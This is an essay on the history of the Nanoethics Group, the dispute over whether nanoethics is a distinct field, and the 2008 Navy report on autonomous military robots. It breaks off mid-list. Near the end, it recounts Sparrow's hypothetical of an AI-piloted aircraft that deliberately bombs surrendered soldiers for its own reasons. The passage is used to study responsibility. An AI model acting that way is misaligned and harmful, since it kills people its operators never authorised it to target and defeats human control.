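# The Nanoethics Group and its turn to robot ethics

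## How the Nanoethics Group began and why it widened its subject

The Nanoethics Group was a research organisation that two philosophers, Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, launched in October 2005 to study the social and ethical effects of nanotechnology. Under Lin it settled at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo, began to study other technologies too, and took its current name, the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group. The work that brought it international press coverage was a report on autonomous military robots, which Lin wrote with the roboticist George Bekey and the philosopher Keith Abney. They completed it in December 2008 for the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy.

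### Nanotechnology and its ethics

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, the range from small molecules to viruses. Industry took an interest because familiar substances can change in strength, colour or reactivity at that size. In the mid-2000s people also used the word for molecular manufacturing, a far more speculative idea in which machines would build products atom by atom. In the press release announcing its launch, the Nanoethics Group (2005) said nanotechnology could lead to digital monitors as flexible as plastic wrap and, in the distant future, steak made without a cow. The founders also cited a survey by the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington. About 40% of the concerns participants raised were about unknown effects, regulation or health risks. Others were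 about the environment, privacy, military uses, social upheaval and "playing God".

Nanoethics is the study of the ethical and social questions that nanotechnology raises. Philosophers dispute whether it is a distinct field. In an article for the magazine *The Scientist*, which a blog excerpted as *In the context of nanotechnology* (2005), Lin granted that many of its questions were familiar to philosophers, but he thought that considering them in this setting could still bring new insights.

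One of the questions, human enhancement, soon became a subject in its own right. Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human abilities above the normal range rather than to treat illness. In 2005 the founders gave the example of an artificial red blood cell, which might keep oxygen flowing during a heart attack but would also boost a healthy athlete's performance, much as steroids do. They asked whether regulators should treat the two uses differently.

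The distinction is hard to draw because "normal" can mean normal for the species or normal for the person. Lin's team later worked through an example in a course outline, which appears in a final report to the Navy by Opava, Arens and colleagues (2011), *The California Central Coast Research Partnership*. Two very short children are the same age and height, but one has short parents and the other has a glandular disorder. Growth hormone is therapy for both if the standard is what is normal for the species. If the standard is what each child would naturally have become, it is therapy for the child with the disorder but enhancement for the child of short parents, even though both have the same social problems and can expect the same result. The team offered this as one possible answer for class discussion, along with the opposing view that trying to enhance ourselves is wrong in any case because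 it treats human qualities as products and not as gifts.

### The launch in Santa Barbara

The founders issued their press release on 3 October 2005 from Santa Barbara, where both had earned doctorates at the University of California. Allhoff taught at Western Michigan University and had recently been a research fellow at the American Medical Association's Institute of Ethics. His dissertation was on evolution and ethics, according to the Center for Philosophy of Science's *Fritz Allhoff*. Lin, the research director, had a background in biosciences. He told the local newspaper New Times, for *Speaking Hypothetically*, that he had spent several years in the technology industry, some of them in public relations. His industry experience probably explains why the founders boasted in the release that the group's leaders were professional ethicists with qualifications in communications as well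 as nanotechnology.

They called the group a "non-partisan think tank". A week later, in a release about a conference talk, the Nanoethics Group (2005) said its job was to identify and evaluate possible harms, bring balance to the debate, and educate and advise organisations and the public as a basis for policy and responsible research. Lin placed the group between business executives who wanted to brush ethical concerns aside and alarmists who predicted doom, and he thought the truth was "somewhere in the middle".

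The label meant something at the time, because Lin and Allhoff were promising not to start from either side of an existing quarrel over nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which promotes the technology, welcomed their group in *Nanoethics heats up*, along with another new body, the Center on Nanotechnology and Society at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Foresight expected the Illinois centre's head, Nigel Cameron, to oppose the more radical uses of nanotechnology, especially on the human body. But the founders gave no reason why the truth should lie midway between the two camps.

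Not all of their own scenarios were moderate, either. For terrorism, they imagined radical groups torturing a person by taking the body apart at the molecular level, which nobody in 2005 knew how to do. For privacy, they described eavesdropping devices too small to see, perhaps implanted in people without their knowledge. This at least extended an existing trend towards smaller electronics. The health scenario, the artificial blood cell, has aged best of the three because the problem it raises comes from one product having two uses, and doesn't depend on how fast the technology arrives.

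The founders said they had already been at work for a couple of years. They had joined a task force of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which was preparing policy recommendations for the safe use of molecular manufacturing. They were also working with James Moor, who chaired the philosophy department at Dartmouth College, and John Weckert, a philosopher at the Australian National University and Charles Sturt University. Lin expected to join Dartmouth as a postdoctoral associate under a grant application that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) was considering. Moor and Weckert later joined the founders in writing the group's main work on enhancement.

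### Why start early

Lin had two arguments for studying a technology's harms before they arrive. One, which he made at the launch, was that people might have managed pollution, urban sprawl, the arms race and high-tech crime much better if they had thought ahead about electricity, factories, cars, nuclear power and the internet.

The other argument concerns the public's reaction. Lin held that the biotechnology industry had ignored people's worries about genetically modified food and provoked a backlash that crippled progress and sank share prices. The October 2005 conference release mentioned bans in places from Brazil to Germany to Sri Lanka, and warned that some groups were already calling for a moratorium on nanotechnology. Three years later, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) applied the same reasoning to robots in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (from here on, the Navy report). They wrote that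 they wanted to guide research on military robots, not encumber it. They noted that a Defense Department plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 never used the word "ethics", and gave the fate of biotech foods as the reason not to wait for the public to react. They reprinted the passage almost unchanged in *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), their contribution to an anthology on ethics and robotics.

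This argument applies to any new technology that might frighten the public and whose developer has something to lose, so the group could use it beyond nanotechnology, for any subject it took up. It also gives a sponsor a selfish reason to pay for ethics. That helps when applying for funding, but the argument gives a developer who could prevent a backlash with good publicity alone no reason to do more. Lin seems to have accepted this risk. He told New Times that the intelligence officials he briefed on robots might only want to avoid public relations disasters, and that this was fine as long as the drones ended up being used ethically.

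Lin's argument also relies heavily on the history of modified food. Neglect of ethics may have caused the revolt against it, but people might still have rejected the crops after an early and open debate. If so, early attention to ethics would not have spared the industry that revolt, as Lin's argument implies it would have. This doubt does not affect his argument about the harms themselves.

### A new home and two new names

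The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group says it was established at Cal Poly in 2007 and doesn't mention the two years before. Mustang News, the university's student newspaper, gives the same year and calls Lin and Abney the co-founders, whereas the 2005 release calls Allhoff a co-founder. The accounts are compatible if the Cal Poly group counts as a new body, but some people close to it saw it as the old group renamed. A February 2009 post on the Moral Machines blog, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2009), describes the "Ethics + Emerging Technologies Group" as the former Nanoethics Group.

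It is less clear when the group changed "Technologies" to "Sciences" in its name. Lin and colleagues belong to the Ethics & Emerging Technologies Group on the cover of version 1.0.4 of the Navy report and to the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group on the cover of version 1.0.9, though both covers are dated 20 December 2008. Both names also appear in copies of the announcement of 2 February 2009. KurzweilAI's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots to be Released* (2009), a notice on a technology news site, has the older name, while the group's own web copy of its press release has the newer one. The likeliest explanation is that the group revised its own copies later. In that case the older name was still in use in early February 2009, but no exact date for the change has turned up.

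### From enhancement to robots

The group was widening its subject before the Navy paid for any work on robots. In May 2007 Lin used *Nanoethics*, his column on the trade website Nanotechnology Now, for a paper on the ethics of space exploration. He asked how people could fairly claim property in space and whether settlers might want to break away from their mother countries. The paper mentioned nanotechnology only as one of the developments that made commercial space travel look realistic.

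The work on human enhancement also grew out of nanotechnology. The NSF awarded Allhoff and his collaborators a grant for a three-year study of the ethics of using nanotechnology to enhance humans. The study led to *Ethics of Human Enhancement*, a report by Allhoff, Lin, Moor and Weckert (31 August 2009) under NSF awards 0620694 and 0621021. The report, whose title does not mention nanotechnology, answers 25 questions, including whether enhancement is fair to those who go without it, whether parents should enhance children, and whether people with different enhancements could still communicate.

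The enhancement report came out eight months after the Navy report, so the work on enhancement did not simply lead to the work on robots. The two projects ran at the same time, and Lin was the only author they shared. The enhancement study does show that a federal agency would fund this kind of work on a technology other than nanotechnology in the narrow sense. The two subjects were later combined in military ethics, when Lin joined a research consortium's working groups on robotics and on the enhancement of soldiers.

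The push towards robots came largely from Bekey. He had founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California, and during the 1990s he took several large Defense Department contracts and grants to support it. In an interview (Bekey, 2010, *Robots and Ethics*), he said that he had become increasingly uncomfortable with military work, though he did not mean this as direct criticism of the US military. He later served on a robot ethics committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. After his years in Los Angeles, he held an adjunct post in engineering at Cal Poly. There he saw a news item about Lin, who had recently joined the philosophy department and was interested in the ethics of nanotechnology and robotics. Bekey contacted him and they wrote a proposal together. The Office of Naval Research chose it from many competing proposals and funded it, Bekey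 recalled, "under an umbrella grant to the University".

The Navy's files confirm that a broader programme award funded the robot ethics work, at least in the second year. Opava and colleagues describe award N00014-08-1-1209, which ran from 30 September 2008 to the end of 2010, as funding for a Cal Poly programme that the Navy had supported since fiscal year 2002. The programme was meant to build up applied research at the university and encourage high-tech companies in the county. Robot ethics was one of dozens of projects, which also included algae biofuels, earthquake-resistant piers, tracking squid by underwater robot and dairy foods for soldiers. Lin, Bekey and Abney described their part as a continuation of a first year under award N00014-07-1-1152, during which they produced the Navy report. The report's covers are consistent with this, since version 1.0.4 credits only the earlier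 award and version 1.0.9 credits both.

In the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), Lin commended the Office of Naval Research for its foresight. The office funded the work, and the team had to explain how it served the office's priorities. But the idea came from an engineer and a philosopher in San Luis Obispo, and at least the second year's money reached them through a general programme for building up a university. Bekey does not say whether Cal Poly or the Navy chose among the competing proposals. This evidence shows that the Navy was willing to fund robot ethics when someone proposed it, but not that it sought out such work.

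Abney, a senior lecturer in philosophy who worked on technology and biomedical ethics, was the report's third author. Colin Allen, Peter Asaro and Wendell Wallach, who had all written on the ethics of machines, served as consultants, and the computer scientist David Janzen joined for the second year. Allhoff, Moor and Weckert did not co-write the Navy report. Allhoff did not break with the team, since its course outline lists an essay he was expected to contribute to a planned anthology on robot ethics.

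By early 2010 the Cal Poly group's work centred on robots. Lin had an ethics fellowship at the US Naval Academy, which the team called a direct result of the first year's research, and MIT Press had given them a contract for the anthology. They also sought civilian funding. Their August 2009 proposal to the NSF on robot ethics received two ratings of "excellent", two of "very good" and one of "good", but was not funded because the budget ran short. They submitted a revised version in January 2010, asking for about $300,000 over three years.

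### The group and its founders since

In 2026 Lin still directs the group, with Ryan Jenkins as associate director, Abney as senior fellow and about twenty other fellows, nine of them from outside Cal Poly. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group lists its subjects as AI and robotics, bioengineering, cybersecurity, digital media and materials science, especially in security and defence, along with the governance of the Arctic and outer space. The list no longer names nanotechnology. The NSF did eventually fund the group's work on robots, though for civilian use. In October 2022 Cal Poly announced a grant of over $700,000 for a four-year study of robot kitchens, according to its *Awarded Federal Grant to Study Robot Kitchens*. Allhoff stayed at Western Michigan University, where he is a professor of philosophy working mainly on bioethics. He took a law degree at the University of Michigan in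 2014 and, according to WMed's *Fritz Allhoff, JD, PhD*, clerked for the chief justice of the Alaska Supreme Court before a fellowship at Stanford Law School.

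## The 2007 anthology and the dispute over whether nanotechnology needed its own ethics

The Nanoethics Group's first book was an anthology, *Nanoethics: The Ethical and Social Implications of Nanotechnology*, which Wiley published in summer 2007. Allhoff, Lin, Moor and Weckert edited it. Lin told New Times that they spent six months finding people to write its 26 chapters, and that publishers then bid against each other for the book. Critics were already asking whether nanotechnology needed its own ethics, and by November Allhoff had conceded much of their case.

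### The anthology

The book runs to 385 pages in seven parts. The early parts introduce the technology and the difficulty of predicting it. The middle parts cover health and the environment, democratic control, and the effects on privacy, war, schools and poor countries. The last part, "The Distant Future?", has chapters on molecular manufacturing, space, artificial intelligence and life extension. Lin thought other work on nanoethics usually stopped at near-term hazards to health and the environment, and wanted the group to "peek over the horizon".

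Right after the opening chapter, the editors reprinted "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 *Wired* article by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy warned that people had grown so used to scientific breakthroughs that they no longer asked whether a new technology was safe. He proposed a moratorium on some research until scientists understood its consequences. The next chapter is testimony to Congress by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was far more hopeful. This pairing fits the founders' promise to take neither side. But Joy and Kurzweil both took the most radical forecasts seriously, so neither represented the researchers who doubted those forecasts.

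Lin and Allhoff wrote the opening chapter, "Nanoscience and Nanoethics: Defining the Disciplines". They defined nanotechnology by both its scale and the novel properties it exploits. Part of their case for studying its ethics, as Jason Robert (2008) put it in *Review of Nanoethics*, was that nobody can consistently proclaim that nanotechnology will be revolutionary and deny that it could affect people's well-being. Lin published an excerpt from the chapter in his Nanotechnology Now column as "Why the Future Needs Nanoethics", a title that answered Joy's.

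The consistency argument works against enthusiasts who call nanotechnology revolutionary but dismiss the ethical questions about it. It doesn't show that any of those questions are new. In the group's announcement of the book, Lin said that any new technology brings problems of its own or at least gives existing arguments "a new dimension". The second claim is much easier to defend than the first, and most of the dispute that followed was about whether it was enough to justify a separate ethics for nanotechnology.

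In his chapter on military uses, Daniel Moore noted that the US Army had set up a research institute for soldier technologies in 2002. According to New Times, he speculated that nanotechnology could end large-scale conflicts and leave advanced nations carrying out police actions in less developed ones. The paper also predicted that nanotechnology would make war easier and cheaper, which is hard to reconcile with an end to large-scale conflicts. A rich country that can fight at little cost has less reason to hold back, and the people subjected to a police action may see it as a war.

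The anthology included a chapter on artificial intelligence, J. Storrs Hall's "Ethics for Artificial Intellects". Congress had already linked the two fields in its 2003 law on nanotechnology research, which required attention to societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence beyond human capacity. The editors put Hall's chapter in the part on the distant future, between chapters on space and life extension. Yet Lin told New Times in the summer of 2007 that it was not too early to discuss autonomous killing robots, even if they were five, ten or twenty years away. He and his co-authors completed the Navy report about sixteen months later.

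Robert also found the division between near and distant issues contrived and thought several chapters were in the wrong part. His main complaint was that many chapters had few references, so readers could not tell how their topics connected with existing work in ethics and science policy. Kevin Elliott made such connections in his review for the Philosophy of Science Association, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2022. He cited Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* and Heather Douglas's papers on values in science.

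Robert still judged the collection useful, if uneven. He especially valued the chapters on public participation by Colin Farrelly and by Jack Stilgoe and James Wilsdon. He also praised a chapter on enhancement by David Guston and two colleagues. Robert disclosed that he worked at the centre Guston directed and that the chapter thanked him in a footnote. Dennis Rouvray reviewed the book more favourably in Chemistry World. He found the arguments clear and the later chapters "increasingly scary", and he recommended the book to everyone.

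The group's members produced two companion books. Allhoff and Lin edited a second anthology, *Nanotechnology and Society* (Springer, 2008). Introducing it in *Book Review*, Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent described them as among the most active scholars in the field. Allhoff and Lin then wrote a textbook with Moore, *What Is Nanotechnology and Why Does It Matter?* (Wiley-Blackwell, 2010).

### Keiper's criticism and the replies

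Adam Keiper's *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (2007) made the best-known case against the new field. Keiper published the essay in spring 2007, before the anthology came out, in The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society that he edited. He described the Nanoethics Group in passing as a "three-man operation".

He began by comparing nanoethics with bioethics. When bioethics took shape in the 1960s, its practitioners applied old methods to medicine, a long-established practice. Nanoethicists were studying a science that had barely started, and many of the harms they discussed would come from machines that might be impossible to build.

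Keiper blamed much of this on the word "nanotechnology", which covered two very different fields. One was a branch of materials science, with products such as stain-resistant clothing already on sale and about $1.4 billion a year in US government funding. The other was molecular manufacturing, which a tiny group of researchers studied through calculations and computer models, without federal research money. The materials raised a narrow set of familiar concerns, mainly about safety, and the machines that might raise extraordinary ones did not exist. This is a fair criticism of the group's early publicity, because the founders' torture scenario depended on molecular manufacturing, while the money and products that made the subject look urgent came from materials science.

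Keiper thought the confusion over facts would be hard to clear up, because a technology that people can imagine may be impossible, may never arrive even if it is possible, or may arrive in a form they didn't expect. If each of those three steps had an even chance of going as predicted, one forecast in eight would come true. He also complained that nanoethicists proposed policies nobody could carry out, such as arms control for weapons that had not been invented, and that they took their values from current fashions such as sustainable development without asking which human goods were worth defending.

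The New Atlantis printed three replies in its summer issue. In his reply, Lin accepted many of Keiper's observations but not the conclusion. He wrote that if nanoethics and bioethics began in such different circumstances, perhaps bioethics was the wrong standard. He argued that nanotechnology was costing money, making money and producing goods, so there was something to study whatever philosophers thought of the word. He agreed that the future was uncertain but thought this was a reason to prepare for many scenarios, as governments do for terrorism without knowing how the next attack will come. He also pointed out that people still disagree about the deepest questions in the abortion debate, and that ethicists would never start if they had to settle such questions first.

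Lin also proposed that ethicists work continually as a technology develops, rather than only before it arrives or only afterwards. Nobody knows enough about the harms and benefits beforehand, and if ethicists wait until afterwards, some of the harm will already have happened. Lin traced the idea to a 1960 article on automation by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

Keiper replied by asking whether the world would be better if universities had employed automobile ethicists in 1900, perhaps with a journal called *CarEthics*. The joke depends on the reader finding the idea absurd, but Lin had just mentioned pollution and urban sprawl as effects of the car worth anticipating. Keiper needed to show that the ethicists of 1900 would have missed these effects, or that nobody would have listened to them. That may well be true, but he didn't argue for it.

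He also accused Lin of reversing himself by admitting that the facts were not yet in. This seems unfair, since Lin could admit that and still want to start with the available facts. But his continual method gives little support to the last part of his anthology, because ethicists cannot keep pace with a technology that isn't developing.

The historians Cyrus Mody, Patrick McCray and Jody Roberts replied that nanoethics was overdue. Transistors were shrinking to the nanoscale, so the whole microelectronics industry would soon count as nanotechnology. That industry was more than fifty years old and had put 29 sites in one California county on the federal list for toxic clean-up, yet no body of professional ethicists had examined it. The historians wanted a broad field of "nano studies", in which social scientists would supply evidence on, for example, how the government's nanotechnology programme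 was changing science teaching. McCray posted a longer version of the reply on a blog as *Need for Nanoethics??* (2007). It includes a footnote explaining that two of the three had trained as materials scientists and the other as a chemist, so they were not outsiders to the science.

Keiper replied that a broad enough definition of nanotechnology could include any industry with a troubled past, and that pollution and offshoring had been policy concerns for years without full-time ethicists. The first point is a good one, because if microelectronics counts as nanotechnology, readers can tell very little from the name "nanoethics" about which problems the field addresses.

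The third letter came from Rosalyn Berne, who studied the ethics of nanotechnology at the University of Virginia. She thought that premature ethics would at worst have no effect. Keiper disagreed because he thought bad forecasts could lead governments to hold back useful technology or encourage harmful technology. He was assuming that officials listen to ethicists, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the field was detached from practical politics.

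### Old questions in a new setting

Several philosophers accepted that nanotechnology deserved scrutiny but denied that it needed its own moral theory. Chris MacDonald titled an article for *The Scientist* *Nanotech is Novel; the Ethical Issues Are Not*. In *Nanoethics: What's New?*, Paul Litton (2007) responded to writers who wanted a new approach to ethics, separate from existing moral theories. He called a framework made specially for nanotechnology "both impossible and unnecessary". He argued that the predicted problems already arose in medicine and genetics, and that solving them would mean balancing familiar values such as autonomy and fairness. He wanted ethical attention to go to safety and environmental studies for the time being, and to preparing for unforeseeable consequences.

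Swierstra and Rip (2007), in *Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics*, looked at how people argue about new and emerging science and technology (NEST). They held that there might be no specific ethics of nanotechnology, but that there was one of emerging technologies in general, with stock arguments that supporters and opponents reuse for each new technology. The exchange in The New Atlantis fits this well. Lin argued from modified crops, cloning and the internet, Keiper argued from cars and plastics, and very little of what either wrote depended on size. Swierstra and Rip did allow two issues specific to nanotechnology: how size matters, and what happens when people delegate agency to smart devices.

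### What Allhoff conceded and what he defended

Allhoff (2007) questioned the coherence of nanoethics in *On the Autonomy and Justification of Nanoethics*, although he had co-founded the Nanoethics Group and his anthology had come out three months earlier. He began with the US government's definition of nanotechnology, which is close to the one in his and Lin's opening chapter and requires unique phenomena that allow novel applications as well as the right scale. Allhoff saw no principled reason to exclude a structure of 110 nanometres, just over the usual limit. He also wondered whether baseball bats strengthened with carbon nanotubes would qualify, since hitting a ball is hardly a novel application. He argued that nanoethics can be no more coherent than the technology it is about.

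He then took six groups of issues and found an older parallel for each.

| Issue in nanotechnology | Older parallel | Question they share |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | Cloning after Dolly the sheep | Are the existing rules fair and effective? |
| Research funding | US spending on defence against bioterrorism | Would the money do more good elsewhere? |
| Equity | Genetic interventions | Is it fair if only some people can afford the benefits? |
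| Environment, health and safety | Asbestos | How should people act on a suspected hazard? |
| Privacy | The Patriot Act of 2001 | How much privacy should people give up for security? |
| Medicine | Chemotherapy, X-rays and gene therapy | Do the benefits justify the risk to the patient? |

A supporter of nanoethics could reply that nanotechnology will make these old issues so much bigger that existing moral thinking will fail. Allhoff answered with two graphs. One showed the world record for the mile falling from 4 minutes 14.4 seconds in 1913 to 3 minutes 43.1 seconds in 1999, an improvement of about 12%, which nobody calls a revolution. The other showed the number of transistors in Intel's processors rising from 2,300 in 1971 to 1.7 billion by 2007, a roughly 740,000-fold increase, which was a revolution. He could not say what the vertical axis should measure on a graph for nanotechnology.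 Strength was one candidate, but materials 250 times stronger than steel are a far smaller advance than Intel's. Another was "human transcendence of biology", which he found barely intelligible. He cited a book by Kurzweil for the phrase, months after printing Kurzweil's testimony in the anthology.

The graphs are less decisive than they look. Allhoff defined a revolution as a change large enough to make people rethink basic premises, and he granted that computing had been through one. But he also held that even a doubling of life expectancy would leave basic moral precepts unchanged, because happiness and autonomy would still matter. By that standard, it is hard to see how more transistors could have changed them either. His underlying argument, that changes in quantity don't alter moral principles, would apply to every technology.

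Allhoff then compared nanoethics with established fields. Unlike nanoethics, each of these can plausibly be said to have a moral concern of its own, which would give it what he called a metaphysical justification. Medical ethics deals with the vulnerability of the sick, business ethics with the duties of executives to shareholders and others, environmental ethics with the limits of cost-benefit analysis, and neuroethics, the newest of them, with the question of what a person is.

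Allhoff conceded that nanotechnology raises no unique moral issue, that it does not magnify old issues beyond what existing moral frameworks can handle, and that it needs no independent branch of ethics. He still defended a "pragmatic" justification for nanoethics. Nanotechnology will affect people's welfare and rights, someone has to examine those effects, and the public needs forums in which to discuss them. This justification is weaker because it could lapse if circumstances changed. But Allhoff suspected that established fields such as medical ethics also have only pragmatic justifications. If he was right, his concession weakens the case for nanoethics much less than it first appears to.

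His asbestos example supports the part he kept. Doctors had documented deaths from asbestos since the early 1900s, but researchers established the link with the cancer mesothelioma only in 1960, and about 10,000 Americans were still dying of asbestos-related diseases each year. People responded badly throughout this period, even though the question of how to act on a suspected hazard was not new.

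Allhoff addressed Lin's earlier claim that the setting of nanotechnology "can reveal new insights" only in a footnote. He allowed that philosophers sometimes revise a principle after thinking about a particular case, but he strongly doubted that they could learn anything from a nanotechnology case that they could not learn from another. In a later reference entry on nanoethics, Weckert wrote that it is plausibly not a separate branch of applied ethics, but that it isn't clear that this matters. Ferrari (2010), in *Nanoethics: In Search of Legitimation*, reports that the philosopher Armin Grunwald was harsher, criticising four arguments made by the field's defenders, including the argument that nanoethics must have a subject because so much money had gone into it.

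### A test case: listening devices too small to see

The founders' 2005 example of invisible eavesdropping devices is a good test of the "nothing new" verdict. Allhoff discussed a similar device, the radio tag that shops use to track goods, which consists of a small circuit and an antenna. Jeroen van den Hoven had also used these tags in the anthology's chapter on privacy. Allhoff expected them to become too small to see with the naked eye. He treated the moral problem as a trade-off between privacy and security, the same one Americans faced when the Patriot Act let the government intercept more communications. The main difference he saw was that someone other than the government might control the device, and he considered that morally insignificant.

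He is right that secretly recording a private conversation is objectionable for the same reasons whether the microphone is in a lamp or in a speck of dust. But his trade-off applies better to government wiretaps than to eavesdropping by a jealous husband or a prying employer, which makes nobody more secure. Courts can also review a government's wiretap, but nobody can hold a private listener accountable if the device can't be traced.

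Invisibility also changes the remedies. People protect themselves by closing a door or searching a room, and a ban on bugging works only if someone can find the bugs. If nobody could find them, lawmakers might have to control the sale of the devices or the use of the recordings instead. Undetectable bugs therefore make an old moral question more pressing and raise a partly new question of policy. Swierstra and Rip's remark that size matters seems correct here, and so does Allhoff's view that the work is worth doing even without a new moral theory.

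This is awkward for an ethics group named after one technology. If the questions are really about privacy, safety and fairness, the group has no reason in principle to stop at nanotechnology, and it has a practical reason to concentrate there only while nanotechnology raises the pressing problems. The later name, Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, fits Swierstra and Rip's position much better. There is no evidence that the dispute caused the change, and Lin was already writing about space in May 2007. Keiper's objection also still applies to the wider name, since "emerging sciences" is vaguer than "nanotechnology" and ethicists can be premature about any emerging science.

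## The Navy report on how a robot soldier should decide and who answers for it

The Navy report, which Lin and colleagues called a preliminary investigation, is just over a hundred pages long and focuses on armed robots. Its chapter on programming morality draws on *Moral Machines*, a 2008 book by two of the consultants, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. The third consultant, Peter Asaro, contributed to the chapter on law. Lin and colleagues wanted to complement a more technical study that the roboticist Ronald Arkin was doing for the US Army. They also thanked Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, whose case against armed robots they tried to answer.

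### Definitions and the standard to meet

The report defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, where thinking means making at least some decisions without an outside controller. The Predator drone qualifies because it does some of its own navigation, even though a person decides when to fire. A landmine doesn't, because its only processing is a switch that responds to pressure. A machine is autonomous if, once activated, it can operate in the real world "without any form of external control" for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. The report deliberately leaves free will and moral responsibility out of this definition, so a machine can be autonomous even if its program determines everything it does.

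They adopted Arkin's standard that a robot soldier need not be morally perfect but should behave better than human soldiers, especially by committing fewer war crimes. Arkin expected robots to have an advantage because they feel no fear or anger and need not protect themselves, so they can hold their fire when a human soldier would shoot.

To show how low this bar was, Lin and colleagues quoted a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's Office. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines thought non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. About 10% said they had mistreated an Iraqi non-combatant when it wasn't necessary. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

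These figures support the claim about cruelty, since a machine without hatred has no motive to abuse a prisoner. They are much weaker evidence about mistakes. Soldiers also kill civilians because they misread a situation, and the survey figures give no rate for such errors to compare with a robot's. The authors conceded in their conclusions that meeting even this standard posed "daunting challenges", chiefly in target recognition.

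### Rules, consequences and learning

If designers can foresee every situation a robot will meet, they can choose the right response to each in advance. Lin and colleagues called this operational morality. They thought it would fail as robots became more complex and worked in less predictable places. Such robots would need functional morality, some ability to assess moral considerations themselves. Engineers could try to build this ability top-down, by giving the robot moral rules, or bottom-up, by letting the robot learn moral behaviour from experience.

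The authors considered two sets of fixed rules. The first came from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, and should never treat others merely as a means to an end. The authors objected that his approach is hard to apply and ignores consequences. The second came from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who gave his robots three laws in order of priority. A robot must not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that breaks the first law, and protect itself unless that breaks either of the other two.

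Asimov's own stories exposed many of the problems with his laws. A robot that doesn't know a glass of water is contaminated could serve it without breaking the first law as written. Asimov later added the words "to its knowledge", but then a criminal could divide a murder among several robots. One places the dynamite, another attaches a cord and a third lights it, and none of them knows enough to recognise the harm. The clause forbidding harm through inaction might make a robot keep abandoning its work to protect people from small risks, such as working near X-ray machines, but a robot without that clause could start an automatic firing sequence and then let a civilian wander into the line of fire. The first law would also make a robot useless as an infantryman, because it could never harm a human.

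This last objection rules out Asimov's laws but not all fixed rules, because a rule can permit killing enemy combatants. The divided murder is a more general problem, because someone dies even though every robot follows its rules perfectly.

Utilitarianism replaces the list of rules with one instruction, to choose the action with the best overall consequences. A robot following it would have to predict how each option would affect everyone concerned, with incomplete information and in time to act. Even if it calculated correctly, it could choose an unjust action, such as executing an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot.

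A robot could learn from trial, error and feedback, somewhat as a child does, so programmers wouldn't have to write down every rule. But Lin and colleagues thought learning systems worked best with one clear goal, and a robot on a battlefield would have several goals and confusing information. In an unfamiliar situation, it would have no general rule to fall back on. They also noted that neural networks, which learn patterns from data, produce no explanation of their choices, which would be a serious drawback for anyone investigating a wrongful killing.

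The report therefore favoured a hybrid of rules and learning, modelled on virtue ethics. This tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, focuses on the character an agent should have rather than on which rule applies to an act. People acquire virtues through practice, and many virtues depend on a person's role, as good eyesight does for a rifleman. A robot might learn good habits from experience, while a top-down account of the virtues would check them. General kindness would be unsuitable, because the robot had to be fierce towards enemies and gentle towards comrades. The report proposed giving it a "virtuous partial character" and keeping it out of situations that this character could not handle.

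The hybrid plausibly describes how people learn to behave, but it is far from a design. The authors recognised that engineers would have to find a way to represent virtues in software, but didn't offer one. They also didn't say what should happen when a learned habit conflicts with a rule, which is when a hybrid most needs a clear design.

### The laws of war as a stand-in

Lin and colleagues proposed that obedience to the laws of war and the rules of engagement should stand in for morality until engineers could build a virtuous robot. Engineers would not have to decide which moral theory was correct, because governments and armies had already written the rules. Early robots would also have narrow tasks, such as patrolling a border, so they would need only the rules for those tasks.

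This brings back the fixed rules the authors had just criticised, and these are less precise than Asimov's. The laws of war require discrimination, which means telling combatants from civilians, and proportionality, which means using no more force than the military aim justifies. They don't forbid all civilian deaths. Under the doctrine of double effect, an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians can be permissible if the attackers don't intend those deaths, don't use them as a means, and have an aim important enough to outweigh them. The philosopher Michael Walzer added that attackers must try to reduce the danger to civilians even at some risk to themselves. Arkin thought robots could do this better than soldiers, who would be risking their lives.

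None of these principles includes a number. Lin and colleagues asked whether an attack becomes wrong when expected civilian deaths exceed combatant deaths, or when they reach half that figure. They also asked whether killing one high-ranking combatant could justify five civilian deaths. They wrote that a robot might need an exact figure and that the rules of engagement didn't supply one.

Soldiers have no set ratio either, but they can judge each case and explain their judgement afterwards. An engineer who enters a ratio decides in advance for every house and village the robot will approach. The problem would remain if the robot learned from examples, because whoever chose them would influence the threshold it learned.

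### Sparrow's objection

Even if a robot broke the law less often than human soldiers, it would sometimes kill wrongly. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that nobody could fairly be blamed when it did. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for reasons of its own, perhaps because prisoners are a burden to guard or because it wants revenge for destroyed robots, and not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken its target.

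Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepted that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objected to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

He then considered who might answer for the bombing:

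- **The programmers** may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. And if the machine learns from experience, its makers can neither predict nor control everything it does. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
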